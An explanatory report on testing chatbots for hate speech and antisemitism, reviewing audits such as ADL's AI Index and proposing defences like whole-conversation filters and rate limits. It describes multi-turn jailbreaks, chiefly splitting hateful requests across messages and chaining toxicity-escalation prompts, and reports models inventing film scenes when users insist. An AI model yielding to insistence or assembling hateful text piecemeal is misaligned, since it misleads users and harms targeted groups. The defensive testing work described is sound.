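The results were much milder in a test that did concern hate. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) had language models argue with each other about derogatory speech in Bangla, in 3,110 dialogues of 16 turns. Escalation averaged 1.04 on a five-point scale, and only 0.48% of the dialogues ended without a resolution. However, in 0.68% of the dialogues (about 21), a model introduced slurs that nobody had used before, for a total of 57 new derogatory words. A filter that checked only for repetition of the user's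 slur would have missed them.

The researchers doubt that the calm reflected any understanding. The model cast as the aggressor made the first move towards peace in 87% of dialogues, while the model cast as the victim did so in 13%. That looks more like a habit of apologising when accused than a judgement about the slur. A chatbot might respond differently to a user who claims to be the injured party than to one who starts the quarrel.

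Conversations can also go wrong without an attacker. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) examines real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply broke no requirements but a later one did. Because the researchers selected conversations for this pattern, the sample shows that it occurs in ordinary use but not how often. The paper also cites a study in which performance on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived over several turns. Some apparent guardrail failures may therefore occur because the model loses track of a long conversation.

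### Agreeing with a user who insists

Sycophancy gives a persistent user another route, because a model may drop a correct answer when the user repeats a wrong one.

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,000 popular films. They first chatted with a model about a film, then asked about its scene with a Hitler reference, whether or not the film had one. If the model didn't confirm that the scene existed, they insisted once more. About 12% of the films do mention Hitler, so a perfect model would have confirmed the scene for only about that share of them.

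| Model | Confirmed after one question | Confirmed after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59% | 77% |
| Average of 12 models | 41% | 53% |

One extra sentence raised the average by 12 percentage points. Newer models weren't always firmer. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5, confirmed only 34% of references after the first question. Claude's figures are impressively low, but they are below 12%, so it must have failed to confirm some references that exist.

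Inventing a film scene isn't hateful, but a model that does so because a user insists the scene exists could also accept a false quotation from a rabbi or an invented document about the Holocaust. A model with a firm rule against Holocaust denial may have no rule about minor fabricated details, and deniers often argue from such details.

### Requests in pieces

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful request split across several messages. Someone who wants a racist leaflet might ask separately for the layout, the slogan and the list of grievances, without any of the requests looking hateful. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which splitting requests this way affected bias and toxicity as well as other kinds of safety.

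Spreading a harmful request over several messages can get past a model's safety training as well as its filters. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, three models that seemed robust when the whole harmful aim came in one message complied much more often when the simulated user approached it in steps. Training on single requests had apparently taught them to recognise the complete request but not its parts.

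### Two audits with opposite results

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, the oldest large audit of repeated provocation, is now mainly of historical interest. The audit started with a sentence saying that a group of people was nice or not nice, and asked Google's PaLM 2 to make it more toxic. It then gave the model its own output and asked again, until PaLM 2's filter blocked a step or the text began to repeat.

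The test covered 1,266 groups: 1,023 ethnic groups, 193 nationalities and 50 religions. For each group, it used two starting sentences and 30 settings for how randomly the model chose its words, which made 75,960 runs in total. About 93% of the runs produced at least one toxic text, and the average run produced 5.1.

The filter protected some groups better than others. It blocked the first request in 24% of runs about religions, 11% of those about nationalities and 5% of those about ethnic groups. A developer who tested only the best-known groups would have overestimated this protection.

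The texts also came to target people the starting sentence hadn't mentioned. Women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people were frequent targets, though they were never starting groups. The texts targeted Jews too, using old tropes about greed and scheming. Across all the models in the study, 10,484 texts mentioned the Holocaust, and an automatic check found that 95% of these misrepresented it, for example by denying it or blaming Jews for it. Jews could only have been a tiny fraction of the starting groups, so most of these texts probably came from chains that began with another group.

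*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) later found the same drift towards people with mental illnesses. The researchers analysed 190,599 texts from one small model, Mistral 7B, and removed only 240 as non-toxic. None of the chains had started with a mental-health group. A test that checks only for hate against the group named in the request would miss this drift.

The audit has important limits. The researchers set PaLM 2's filter to its weakest level, at which it blocked only texts it rated very likely to be harmful. A chain continued only if the filter let the text through, so no text before the last could have received that rating, yet the researchers describe the absence of such ratings as a catastrophic failure. The length of the chains is better evidence of how the filter performed. Two other models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, resisted the same method, and the researchers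 report that Google strengthened its guardrails after they told the company the results.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The audit used 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and open models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. The simulated user revealed an opinion over seven messages, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for a straight answer.

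In 900 of these conversations, the user asked whether Nazism was evil. In a third of them, the user had first said that history judges the Nazis too harshly; in another third, the user was neutral, and in the rest the user revealed nothing beforehand. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 2,608 answers. Only two of these were refusals, and none was rated closer to defending Nazism than to condemning it. GPT, Claude, Grok and Google's Gemma condemned it in the strongest terms in every answer, even to the sympathetic user. Mistral did so in 81% of its answers to that user. In the rest, it still called Nazism evil but attributed that judgement to the consensus of historians.

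The result depends on a correction to the scores for one-word answers. After the last request for a straight answer, many systems replied only "Yes". The judges saw each answer without the conversation and gave some of these a neutral score or a zero. Timoneda rescored them as full condemnation, which is right because the question was whether Nazism was evil.

Users could sway the same systems on other topics. All six moved towards the user's view on pizza. On climate change, Grok's average score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 with an unknown user to 6.8 with a strongly sceptical one. On abortion, DeepSeek's replies followed the user's opinion about three times as strongly after the user had stated it four times as after they had stated it once. So the systems' firmness about Nazism can't be due to a general inability to follow the user. Their training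 had evidently suppressed sycophancy on that subject.

The two audits don't contradict each other, because they measured different things.

| | *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* | Timoneda |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | A more toxic text at each step | A direct answer to a moral question |
| What the model saw | Its own last text, in a separate request | The whole conversation |
| When a run ended | When the filter blocked it or the text repeated | After a fixed script |
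| What counted as failure | Producing toxic text | Excusing or defending Nazism |
| Models | PaLM 2 and others of its period | Six systems available in July 2026 |

A chatbot could condemn Nazism in every conversation and still write Nazi propaganda when a user asks for it as a rewriting task, or refuse every such task and still agree with a user who insists that Jews run the banks. Asking whether Nazism was evil is about the easiest test, because the right answer is one word that nearly everyone knows, while an insinuation about Jews and film studios would be harder.

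The newer audit also ran only 50 conversations per system with the sympathetic user, too few to detect rare failures. A system that failed in 5% of such conversations would have an 8% chance of showing no failures, and one that failed in 0.1% would have a 95% chance. Timoneda tested the closed models through developer APIs and ran the open ones locally. The good result for Grok 4.3 therefore doesn't cover the public bot on X, which has its own instructions and replies inside other people's threads.

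### Designing a test for persistence

A developer's own test should evaluate each conversation as a whole and record whether it contains any hateful reply, at which turn the first one appears, and what the chatbot does afterwards, such as correcting itself or continuing. An average over all replies would hide when the first hateful reply appeared and whether the chatbot recovered.

The regression tests for a change to the instructions should already include hostile threads and conversations containing a bad reply. A test for persistence adds the same request made in many new chats, a false claim the user keeps repeating, and a request split into pieces. It needs both polite and abusive users. ADL's tests, described in the next section, also include multi-step tasks.

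When a conversation fails, the developer can look for the cause by replacing parts of the conversation and rerunning it, much as xAI ran ablations on its instructions. Suppose the developer replaces the chatbot's reply at turn five with a harmless one. If this prevents most of the failures at turn eight, the original reply was causing most of them. If the failure rate hardly changes, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the user's insistence.

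The test also needs enough conversations. At the 0.68% rate of new slurs in the Bangla dialogues, a tester would need about 440 dialogues to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

### Judging the whole conversation

The most direct defence against a harmful request split across several messages is a filter that checks the whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes how to adapt an existing filter, Llama Guard 3, to do this. After each reply, the program gives the filter the full conversation and instructs it to consider where the user's requests are heading. If the filter flags the reply, the program replaces it with a standard refusal. The program should also make this replacement in the conversation history, or the model will keep building on a reply that the user never saw.

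Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes much more computation than checking only the newest message. Over 20 turns of 300 tokens each, a filter that rereads everything processes 63,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 for one that checks only the newest turn. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, avoid much of this computation by turning each message into a compact numerical summary and looking for patterns across the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, their detector reached an F1 of 0.94, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half as many false alarms. All four researchers work for Zscaler, a security company, and they tested attempts to get around safety rules in general, not hate speech in particular.

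False alarms are the main drawback. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports that a detector of this type wrongly flagged 120 of 587 harmless conversations, or 20%, although the researchers had chosen conversations that were hard to judge. At one setting, a simpler detector that relied on risky words flagged 84% of harmless conversations that closely resembled attacks, compared with 25% of other harmless ones. When the researchers adjusted it to flag only 4.9% of harmless conversations, it caught just 18% of the unsafe ones.

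Ordinary chats are easier. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) used about 1,000 real chats to test detectors that add up risk over a conversation. Each detector had a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe conversations in the researchers' own collection. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20%, depending on the detector and how the researchers had set its threshold. They had first removed chats containing words known to be unsafe, which probably took out many legitimate discussions of hate, so a history teacher would probably see more false alarms than the test found.

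It makes most sense to use a conversation-level filter to prompt a closer check, not to block on its own, because a history lesson that moves from German politics in the 1920s to Nazi posters and then to Holocaust denial closely resembles escalation in its overall pattern.

### Acting after a warning

A developer can also make the safeguards depend on the user's earlier messages. After a filter flags one message, the program can lower the filter's threshold for the rest of the conversation so that it acts on weaker signs of hate. The program can also end the chat after a second flag.

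Suppose a user gets the model to produce ten hateful replies, and the output filter has the same independent chance of catching each one. The table shows the chance that at least one gets through.

| Filter's recall | The chat continues | The chat ends after two catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 36% |
| 95% | 40% | 10% |

Both measures help, especially together. In practice, the filter's errors aren't independent. If it misses a coded phrase once, it will probably miss the phrase again, and then no alarm lowers the threshold. The developer needs a better filter to catch such phrases.

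Salmani and Lewis found that replies got worse while the user grew milder. This is a reason to keep the lower threshold for a while, even after the user becomes polite.

The lower threshold interrupts legitimate users more often. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per reply, about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one false alarm, but only 1.7% will contain two or more, which is a good reason not to end a chat after a single alarm. The calculation again assumes that errors are independent, but a teacher analysing propaganda will set off the filter repeatedly for the same reason.

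Guardrails against repeated provocation should respond to hate speech, not to rudeness alone. Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) reports that about a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. According to a Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), the researchers analysed 8 million messages that users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had chosen to share. People who volunteer their chats may not be typical, but a rule that treats every insult as the start of an attack would affect many customers who are only frustrated with a faulty product.

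### Removing text, ending chats and limiting tries

If hostile text makes hateful replies more likely, the program can remove it before the model answers. It might replace an abusive post in a thread with a note that someone made an abusive remark. In Abram's experiment, Sonnet's guest lists were darker than normal only when the irrelevant examples were present, so removing them should restore normal behaviour. The experiment did not show how well a program would recognise what to remove. The codes were ordinary numbers, so a program that deleted every 88 would also delete it from harmless text such as arithmetic.

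Removing hostile text also harms users who need the chatbot to read it, such as a moderator asking what an abusive post means. One compromise is to keep any text the user has asked about and remove other hostile text in the thread. The chatbot should tell the user what it has left out, because otherwise its answer may make no sense.

*TRACE* also describes a milder defence, which leaves the text in place and wraps each user message in a reminder to answer responsibly. This requires few resources and keeps the full text. But a general reminder about harmful content doesn't cover how to treat a quotation, and it could encourage over-refusal. A reminder about hate speech should repeat the policy's distinction between explaining a claim and endorsing it.

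Ending the chat clears the whole context, including the model's own bad replies. At the doubling rates in the earlier table, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is 72% in a single chat and 6% if the turns are split into two chats of five. This benefit disappears if the user can paste the old text into the new chat. The rabbit hole audit worked this way, with each step sent as a separate request and only the last text carried over.

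A fixed limit on chat length is a crude way to get this benefit. Most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured had happened by the sixth reply, so a limit of 30 turns would come too late, and a limit of five would make the chatbot useless for a long piece of work. It is better to end a chat, after a warning, when the user repeatedly tries to get hateful text, and to let them save their work.

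Caddy (2026) reports in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* that Anthropic has introduced rules against being cruel to Claude. Such rules have limited value against hate speech, because a user can ask politely for antisemitic propaganda.

Rate limits reduce the chance that a user will succeed simply by trying many times, a risk the other defences barely address. At the illustrative failure rate of 0.1%, a user with 1,000 tries a day has a 63% chance of success, and a user with 50 has about a 5% chance. Twenty accounts with 50 tries each have the same 63% chance between them. A limit on each account therefore slows down one persistent person but wouldn't have stopped the coordinated users who targeted Tay. To stop a coordinated group, the developer has to count similar requests across accounts, such as a sudden wave of people asking a public bot for "vulgar" remarks about religions.

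A low limit on all messages would mostly inconvenience heavy users, and a limit per internet connection could lock out a whole school. The developer can avoid much of this by counting only requests that a filter has flagged. A person could then ask 200 chemistry questions without reaching the limit, but would have to wait after ten refused hateful requests.

Stricter measures are justified for bots that reply in public than for private assistants. When a wave of provocation begins, the developer can hold flagged public replies for review and stop the bot from answering in the worst threads, without restricting private chats. A user who doesn't get a public reply can still ask the same question in private, and the people the reply would have insulted don't have to read it.

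## Testing a chatbot for antisemitism in ordinary use

People are more likely to encounter antisemitism when they ask a chatbot about a rumour they saw online or upload an article for a summary than when they spend 50 turns trying to provoke it, which most never do. A test of ordinary use therefore needs realistic requests and a way to judge mixed replies, such as an accurate summary that never mentions that the article's claims are false.

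### Choosing what to ask

The tester starts with a list of topics, which should include old tropes about money and power, Holocaust denial, claims about Israel, and wider conspiracy theories that sometimes blame Jews. The tester also needs to include legitimate requests on the same topics, such as help with a history lesson, to catch cases where the chatbot refuses requests it should answer.

Some dangerous replies contain no hate, so a scorer who looks only for antisemitic tropes would miss them. The Forward describes an ADL test of open-source models in which a user supposedly planning an event at a synagogue asked for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. The models gave dangerous answers in 44% of cases.

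Test questions should resemble what people really type. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how chatbots handle conspiracy theories, used questions that a "casually curious" person might ask, perhaps after hearing a politician repeat a theory. Some questions were neutral and others were leading, meaning that they assumed the theory was true. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones, perhaps because a leading question makes it more obvious that something needs correcting. A tester who used only leading questions would have slightly overestimated how well the guardrails worked.

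People ask chatbots questions, but they also request essays, upload documents and share images. A chatbot that rejects an antisemitic trope in one format may repeat it in another, so the tester should score each format separately.

As in tests of a new system prompt, extra prompts are usually worth more than extra runs of the same ones. If a test has m prompts and runs each one k times, the standard error of the average score is roughly

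√(B/m + W/(mk))

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between runs of the same prompt. The table divides 800 chats in three ways, for an invented chatbot that fails 30% of the time, with B = 0.09 and W = 0.12.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 10.7 percentage points |
| 80 | 10 | 3.6 percentage points |
| 800 | 1 | 1.6 percentage points |

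A test with eight prompts would have an error above ten points even if each prompt were run a thousand times, because the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester picked. Repeated runs are still useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally.

Finally, the tester should use the same product as ordinary users, from a new account with memory switched off, and record the date, the model version and whether the chatbot could search the web.

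### Scoring the replies

Two people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it rebuts a trope or just mentions that some people object. The tester should therefore measure their agreement. FitzGerald and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, discounts agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. Alpha is particularly useful for rare results. If two scorers read 100 replies, each marks four as hateful, and they agree on only two of those, alpha is only about 0.48, even though they agree on 96 of the 100 replies.

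In the conspiracy audit, two researchers both scored about a tenth of the replies, using a codebook with ten categories. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was highest (0.95) for "bothsidesing", or presenting a conspiracy theory as equal to established facts. It was lowest (0.65) for whether the chatbot expressed disapproval of the question. FitzGerald and colleagues treat a value above 0.80 as satisfactory and say the disapproval category needs clearer rules.

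Reading 25,000 replies at two minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks of 40 hours, so testers in large tests use a language model to judge most replies and have people check a sample. They should measure the judge's agreement with people separately for each topic, since a judge that detects Holocaust denial may still miss coded language. Where possible, the judge should also come from a different model family than the chatbot.

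Changing the judge can change the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, replaced three of its judges in August, most models' overall scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. Those scores measure general ability, and judgements about antisemitism are probably less stable than judgements about whether an answer is correct.

### The 2025 survey

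ADL published *Generating Hate*, its first large test of this kind, in March 2025. Researchers gave 86 statements to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama and asked each model to reply with one of four letters, which stood for answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They collected 100 answers per statement from each model, or 34,400 in total. They scored each answer from 1 to 4, with 4 the least biased.

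All four models gave some worrying answers. Llama did worst overall. It averaged 3.3 on statements about the Holocaust, while the others averaged 3.8 or 3.9. GPT and Claude did worst on statements about Israel.

The researchers also began some prompts with a name, such as Tova, Fatima or Eric. The average score fell from 3.57 without a name to 3.4 with one, mainly because three of the models gave more biased answers to users with male names. Judging by the totals, each version of the prompt received only about 14 answers per statement, so small differences between names deserve little weight.

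Meta objected that people usually ask chatbots open questions and don't make them choose from a list. Google raised a similar objection and added that ADL had tested a developer version of Gemini rather than the consumer product. Both objections are fair. The prompts also asked for "the most likely answer", which a model could interpret as a request to predict what most people would say. They also told the model to keep explanations to a minimum, which left little room to correct the statement.

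ADL's averages also leave out cases where a model gave no usable answer, which made up 26% of Llama's cases and 1% of Gemini's. A model that averages 3.0 on the 74% of statements it answers would score 3.26 if every refusal counted as a 4, and 2.48 if every refusal counted as a 1. ADL acknowledged that a refusal could be a good sign or another form of bias, and called the study exploratory. The study is better evidence that the models were inconsistent than that any particular one was the most biased.

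### The ADL AI Index

ADL's next test, the AI Index, went well beyond multiple choice. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) announced the index on January 28. The index is based on more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, covering 37 sub-categories in three areas. "Anti-Jewish" covers classic tropes, "anti-Zionist" covers antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, and "extremist" covers the narratives of extremist movements across the political spectrum.

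The five formats were survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. People and AI models scored the replies.

JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists the overall scores out of 100. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* names the version of each chatbot except Grok.

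| Chatbot | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 50 |
| Gemini | 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama | 4 | 31 |
| Grok | Not named | 21 |

The gap between Claude and Grok is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between DeepSeek and Gemini could be. If ADL divided its chats evenly, each model had about 4,200, and random variation alone could move a score by up to 1.5 points either way. The uncertainty is larger than that because chats built on the same prompt tend to fail together. For a single sub-category in a single format, a model would have had only 22 or 23 chats, and its score could easily be 20 points off.

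The models generally did best with classic tropes, such as Jewish control of the media, and worst with extremist material. Daniel Kelley, who directs ADL's technology centre, told JNS that AI companies tend to focus on catastrophic harms, such as help with building a bomb, and should also train their models to recognise particular extremist movements. Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026) reports that Claude repeatedly told testers that the statements they gave it contained antisemitic conspiracy theories and historical errors.

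Grok's results varied greatly with the test format, and a survey alone would have made it look like one of the safest chatbots available. According to Gizmodo, Grok got a perfect survey score for anti-Jewish bias and a nearly perfect one for anti-Zionist bias, but it scored zero on five of the 15 tests (three areas in five formats). If the overall score is a simple average, the 15 scores total about 315 points. The two survey scores make up almost 200 of those, so the other eight non-zero scores would average only about 14.

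### Why document summaries scored worst

On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. In a survey, the model's only task is to judge a single hateful statement. When a user asks for a summary, the model has to reproduce what somebody else wrote, and training encourages it to do so faithfully, in line with rules such as OpenAI's on user-supplied text.

Many of ADL's summary tasks also asked for more than a summary. In one, researchers gave the models an article that denied the Holocaust and asked for talking points to support it, Kelley told JNS. A model that complied wrote new propaganda based on the article. ADL says that some replies argued for the theory that Jews control the financial system without indicating that the theory is harmful. That is a serious failure under any sensible policy, including OpenAI's, because the model is defending the claim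 rather than reporting it.

The scoring probably lowered the results further. ADL gave a model more points if it declined such a request and explained why. A neutral summary that attributed every claim to the article but rebutted none would presumably score badly too, even though the summary itself would express no hate. The next table compares four possible replies to someone who asks only for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust.

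| Reply | Avoids endorsing hate | Counters the claim | Does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the denial as fact | No | No | Yes, badly |
| Declines without a reason | Yes | No | No |
| Attributes each claim to the article | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the same and explains that the claims are false | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last of the four replies is the best for most users. But a company can't tell from a single score whether its chatbot gave the first kind of reply or the third. The first requires training the chatbot not to endorse hate, while the third requires adding a sentence of context. A tester should therefore publish the columns separately.

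### What the Index rewards

ADL's standard, as quoted by Gizmodo, is whether models could "detect and educate against harmful or false theories", so its Index measures counter-speech as well as the absence of hate. Kelley defends this standard by saying that models should add context and push back on harmful tropes. ADL also has some evidence that pushing back works. The Forward reports that "DebunkBot", a language model ADL trained to argue against antisemitic conspiracy theories, reduced antisemitic attitudes among people who talked to it.

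A moderator or historian who wants only a summary doesn't need a rebuttal, but the standard favors a chatbot that lectures them anyway. ADL's release describes no test of legitimate requests, so a chatbot that politely explained why it was refusing all of them might still score well. A school choosing a chatbot for history lessons should look at a test of over-refusal alongside ADL's Index.

The Index also counts anti-Zionist claims as one of its three areas, and people disagree about how much anti-Zionism is antisemitic. ADL says the category covers antisemitism that targets Zionists, not every criticism of Israel. One of its tests used a magazine cover that blamed Zionists for the attacks of September 11, 2001, which repeats an old conspiracy theory about Jews but names Zionists instead. Other sub-categories may be more debatable, and they can affect the ranking. If model A scores 90 on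 anti-Jewish material and 45 in each of the other areas, while model B scores 65 in all three, B leads 65 to 60 overall, but A leads 67.5 to 65 without the anti-Zionist area. Readers who prefer a narrower definition can compare the results by area instead of using the total.

ADL is an advocacy group. The day after it launched the Index, ADL (2026) promoted it in a newsletter that also asked readers to press Congress for safety requirements on AI companies. Poor results for chatbots help that campaign. ADL's executives say that the Index applies the expertise of specialists in extremism, which is an advantage in recognising tropes. ADL also publishes the scores and methodology on the Index's page so that others can check the work, but this doesn't replace a test by a group with no stake in the results.

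Grok's score probably wasn't simply the result of hostility to Musk. Musk has accused ADL of hating Christians, but ADL's chief executive once praised him, and the organisation defended him in 2025 after he made a gesture that many people took for a Nazi salute. ADL also gave Grok a perfect result on part of the survey, which a tester who only wanted to make Grok look bad would be unlikely to do.

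ADL's claim that the Index represents "average users—not bad actors" is more questionable, because few average users ask for arguments in favour of Holocaust denial. Such requests do represent one kind of ordinary user, someone who has no technical tricks but has come across a hateful claim and wants to use it. Grok's score of 21 therefore describes how it handled hateful material that testers gave it, and doesn't mean that 79% of its everyday replies are antisemitic.

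The ranking is also out of date. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) was already comparing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer than the versions in the Index. ADL labels the Index "Beta" and has acknowledged that its results "capture a moment in time". The scores are still useful for seeing which formats are hard for chatbots, but they are poor evidence about which chatbot to choose now.

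### Firmer guardrails on some conspiracy theories than others

The audit by FitzGerald and colleagues allows a comparison between antisemitic conspiracy theories and others. In November 2024, the researchers questioned ChatGPT (two versions), Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about nine theories. They also tested Grok's "Fun Mode", an early edgy persona. Five theories were old, including the claims that the American government was behind the September 11 attacks and that there is a secret plan to replace white populations. Four were new, such as the claim that Donald Trump staged an attempt on his own life.

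The chatbots were generally firmer with theories about race or ethnicity. They showed particularly high levels of disapproval when a question suggested that Jewish elites want white people to die out, and they cited unusually many reliable sources when asked a similar question about Muslims. When a question falsely linked Israel to the September 11 attacks, no chatbot treated the claim as one side of a legitimate debate, not even Grok's Fun Mode, which did so with most other theories.

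The chatbots treated theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy much more gently. They discussed several suspects, often without taking a position, and sometimes recommended books by believers. The researchers suggest that companies are concentrating on topics where a bad answer would make them look racist, though they can't confirm this from outside. Another explanation, at least for Kennedy, is that some questions about his death are still open, as the researchers also mention.

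Part of the evidence for firmer guardrails is weak because the two scorers agreed least on the disapproval category. The evidence that Fun Mode was the chatbot most likely to fail is stronger because it depends on the bothsidesing category, where the scorers agreed nearly perfectly.

FitzGerald and colleagues argue against adding guardrails one topic at a time, since new theories appear faster than companies can list them. They would rather chatbots recognised conspiracist ways of questioning, whatever the subject. This would help against antisemitism, because a chatbot that learns to ask for evidence of any secret plot needs no special rule for a new story about Jewish financiers. But it might also treat a reasonable question about a real cover-up as conspiracist.

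The audit seems to conflict with ADL's results, since all three tests included a claim blaming Jews, Israel or Zionists for the September 11 attacks.

| Test | What the chatbot had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADL survey, 2025 | Choose a letter | All models except GPT showed significant bias |
| Conspiracy audit, data from 2024 | Answer a curious person's question | Frequent disapproval, and no bothsidesing |
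| ADL AI Index, data from 2025 | Read a magazine cover and supply talking points | Many models supplied them |

The comparison is rough because the models and exact claims differed, but the pattern makes sense. An open question gives the chatbot room to reject the claim, a letter doesn't, and a request for talking points implies the claim is worth defending. A company could honestly advertise the middle result even if its product failed in the other two ways.

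### English and Persian

All the tests described so far were in English. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) put the same questions in English and Persian to four chatbots (GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1) between March 9 and 30, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. ADL reports 800 responses from eight prompts, each asked ten times per chatbot and language, but eight prompts would give only 640. Ten would give 800, and one of ADL's tables refers to a tenth prompt.

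All four chatbots identified and rejected antisemitism less clearly in Persian. The most striking example involved a Persian adjective that means roughly "Jewlike" and describes bad character. When researchers used it in a question about American policy, Gemini always called the term antisemitic in English, but its Persian answers mostly treated the question as one about international relations and discussed national interests and strategy.

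Grok's English answers firmly denied that Trump was a puppet of the Jews. One Persian answer denied it only "in the strictest sense", which left open whether it might be true in a looser sense. Gemini's English answers said that the Iranian state spreads antisemitism, while a Persian one said that the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitism was sometimes blurred. Another of Gemini's Persian answers was more careful than evasive, explaining that the verdict depends on the definition of antisemitism and that many observers think Iran's conduct meets the IHRA definition.

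The Persian answers were also shorter and less current. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. Some Persian answers from Claude and Gemini treated the war as hypothetical. In ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), Kelley said that people who receive such different answers are not getting the same product.

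ADL offers two explanations for the softer language. One is that Persian text contains less material that names and rejects antisemitism, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. The other is that the adjective is common in everyday Persian, so the model may treat it as ordinary vocabulary. Native speakers who label training examples might overlook it for the same reason.

These explanations don't account for the missing news, and ADL says the cause is unclear. The most likely cause is that ChatGPT searched the web for its English answers but not for its Persian ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the model can't have learned about a war in 2026 from its original training, and only the English answers included links. If that is the cause, OpenAI could fix the problem by making ChatGPT search as readily in Persian as in English, while the failure to recognise a slur would need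 new training examples.

Machine translation may have exaggerated the difference, since it can easily soften a verdict. ADL had a Gemini model translate the Persian answers into English, although Gemini was one of the chatbots under test. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 answers and some of the key answers quoted in the report. ADL acknowledges the risk from translation, and also that it wrote its prompts from the viewpoint of a user inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The study describes most of its findings with words such as "rarely" and gives no counts, so it shows the direction of the gap better than its size.

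Other research makes a real gap between English and other languages plausible. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT handled conspiracy stories, including some about the Holocaust, better in English than in Ukrainian. Meta's filter also catches a much smaller share of the content it should flag when that content is not in English.

A better test could separate the causes. Researchers could ask the question in Persian and request an answer in English. If the answer improves, the chatbot understood the question but had trouble replying in Persian. They could supply the same news article in both languages to remove the effect of search. They could also add neutral questions, about a football result or a tax rule, to see whether the chatbot is worse at everything in Persian or only at recognising antisemitism. Native speakers should score the original answers, not translations.

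### Before trusting a ranking

A buyer should first check that the ranking covers the product on offer. "Claude" and "Grok" are brands that each cover several versions, and a score for a version no longer on sale applies only to that version. A company that builds a customer-service bot on one of these models will also add its own instructions and filters, which may improve or ruin the result.

Next, the buyer should find the results for the task the chatbot will do. A newspaper that wants to summarise readers' letters should look at the results for document summaries and could ignore those for survey questions. A company with customers in Iran or Germany needs results in Persian or German. If the tester publishes only a total, the buyer cannot tell whether the chatbot failed at their task or at another one.

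The scoring rules should also explain what earns a high score, how refusals are handled, how often people checked the AI judge and how well the scorers agreed. Readers can reasonably ask the tester for some complete replies with their scores. Ten replies near the middle of the scale will reveal more about the rules than ten obvious successes, because they show how the scorers treated neutral summaries and half-hearted corrections.

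Journalists should be careful how they summarize results from ADL's Index. Jewish Insider wrote that ADL had rated Claude best at detecting antisemitism, which is close to what the Index measured. Gizmodo called Grok "the most anti-Semitic chatbot". Grok did validate hateful claims in some tests, but a chatbot can also score low by failing to rebut them, and the Index didn't count how often each chatbot produces antisemitism in public. A fair summary would give the chatbot's version, the date and the tester's standard, and say whether the company disputes the method, as Meta and Google did in 2025.

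An organisation that plans to rely on a chatbot should run its own small test. A school could write 40 requests based on real lessons, including some with a hateful premise, run each five times and have two teachers score the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. This would quickly reveal common faults but could miss rare ones. Even if all 40 requests produced good replies, as many as 7% of similar requests might still fail.

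## Meeting legal duties and answering regulators

Even if a chatbot does well in tests, a single reply can be illegal. Whether it is depends on where people read it, and it is often unclear who is legally responsible.

### Who is responsible for a generated reply

Hate-speech laws are written for words that a person chose. Rules for online platforms are written for text that a user wrote and the company only stored and displayed. Grok's replies in public threads fit neither description. A user writes a question, a model built by xAI generates an answer whose words no person chose, and X displays it.

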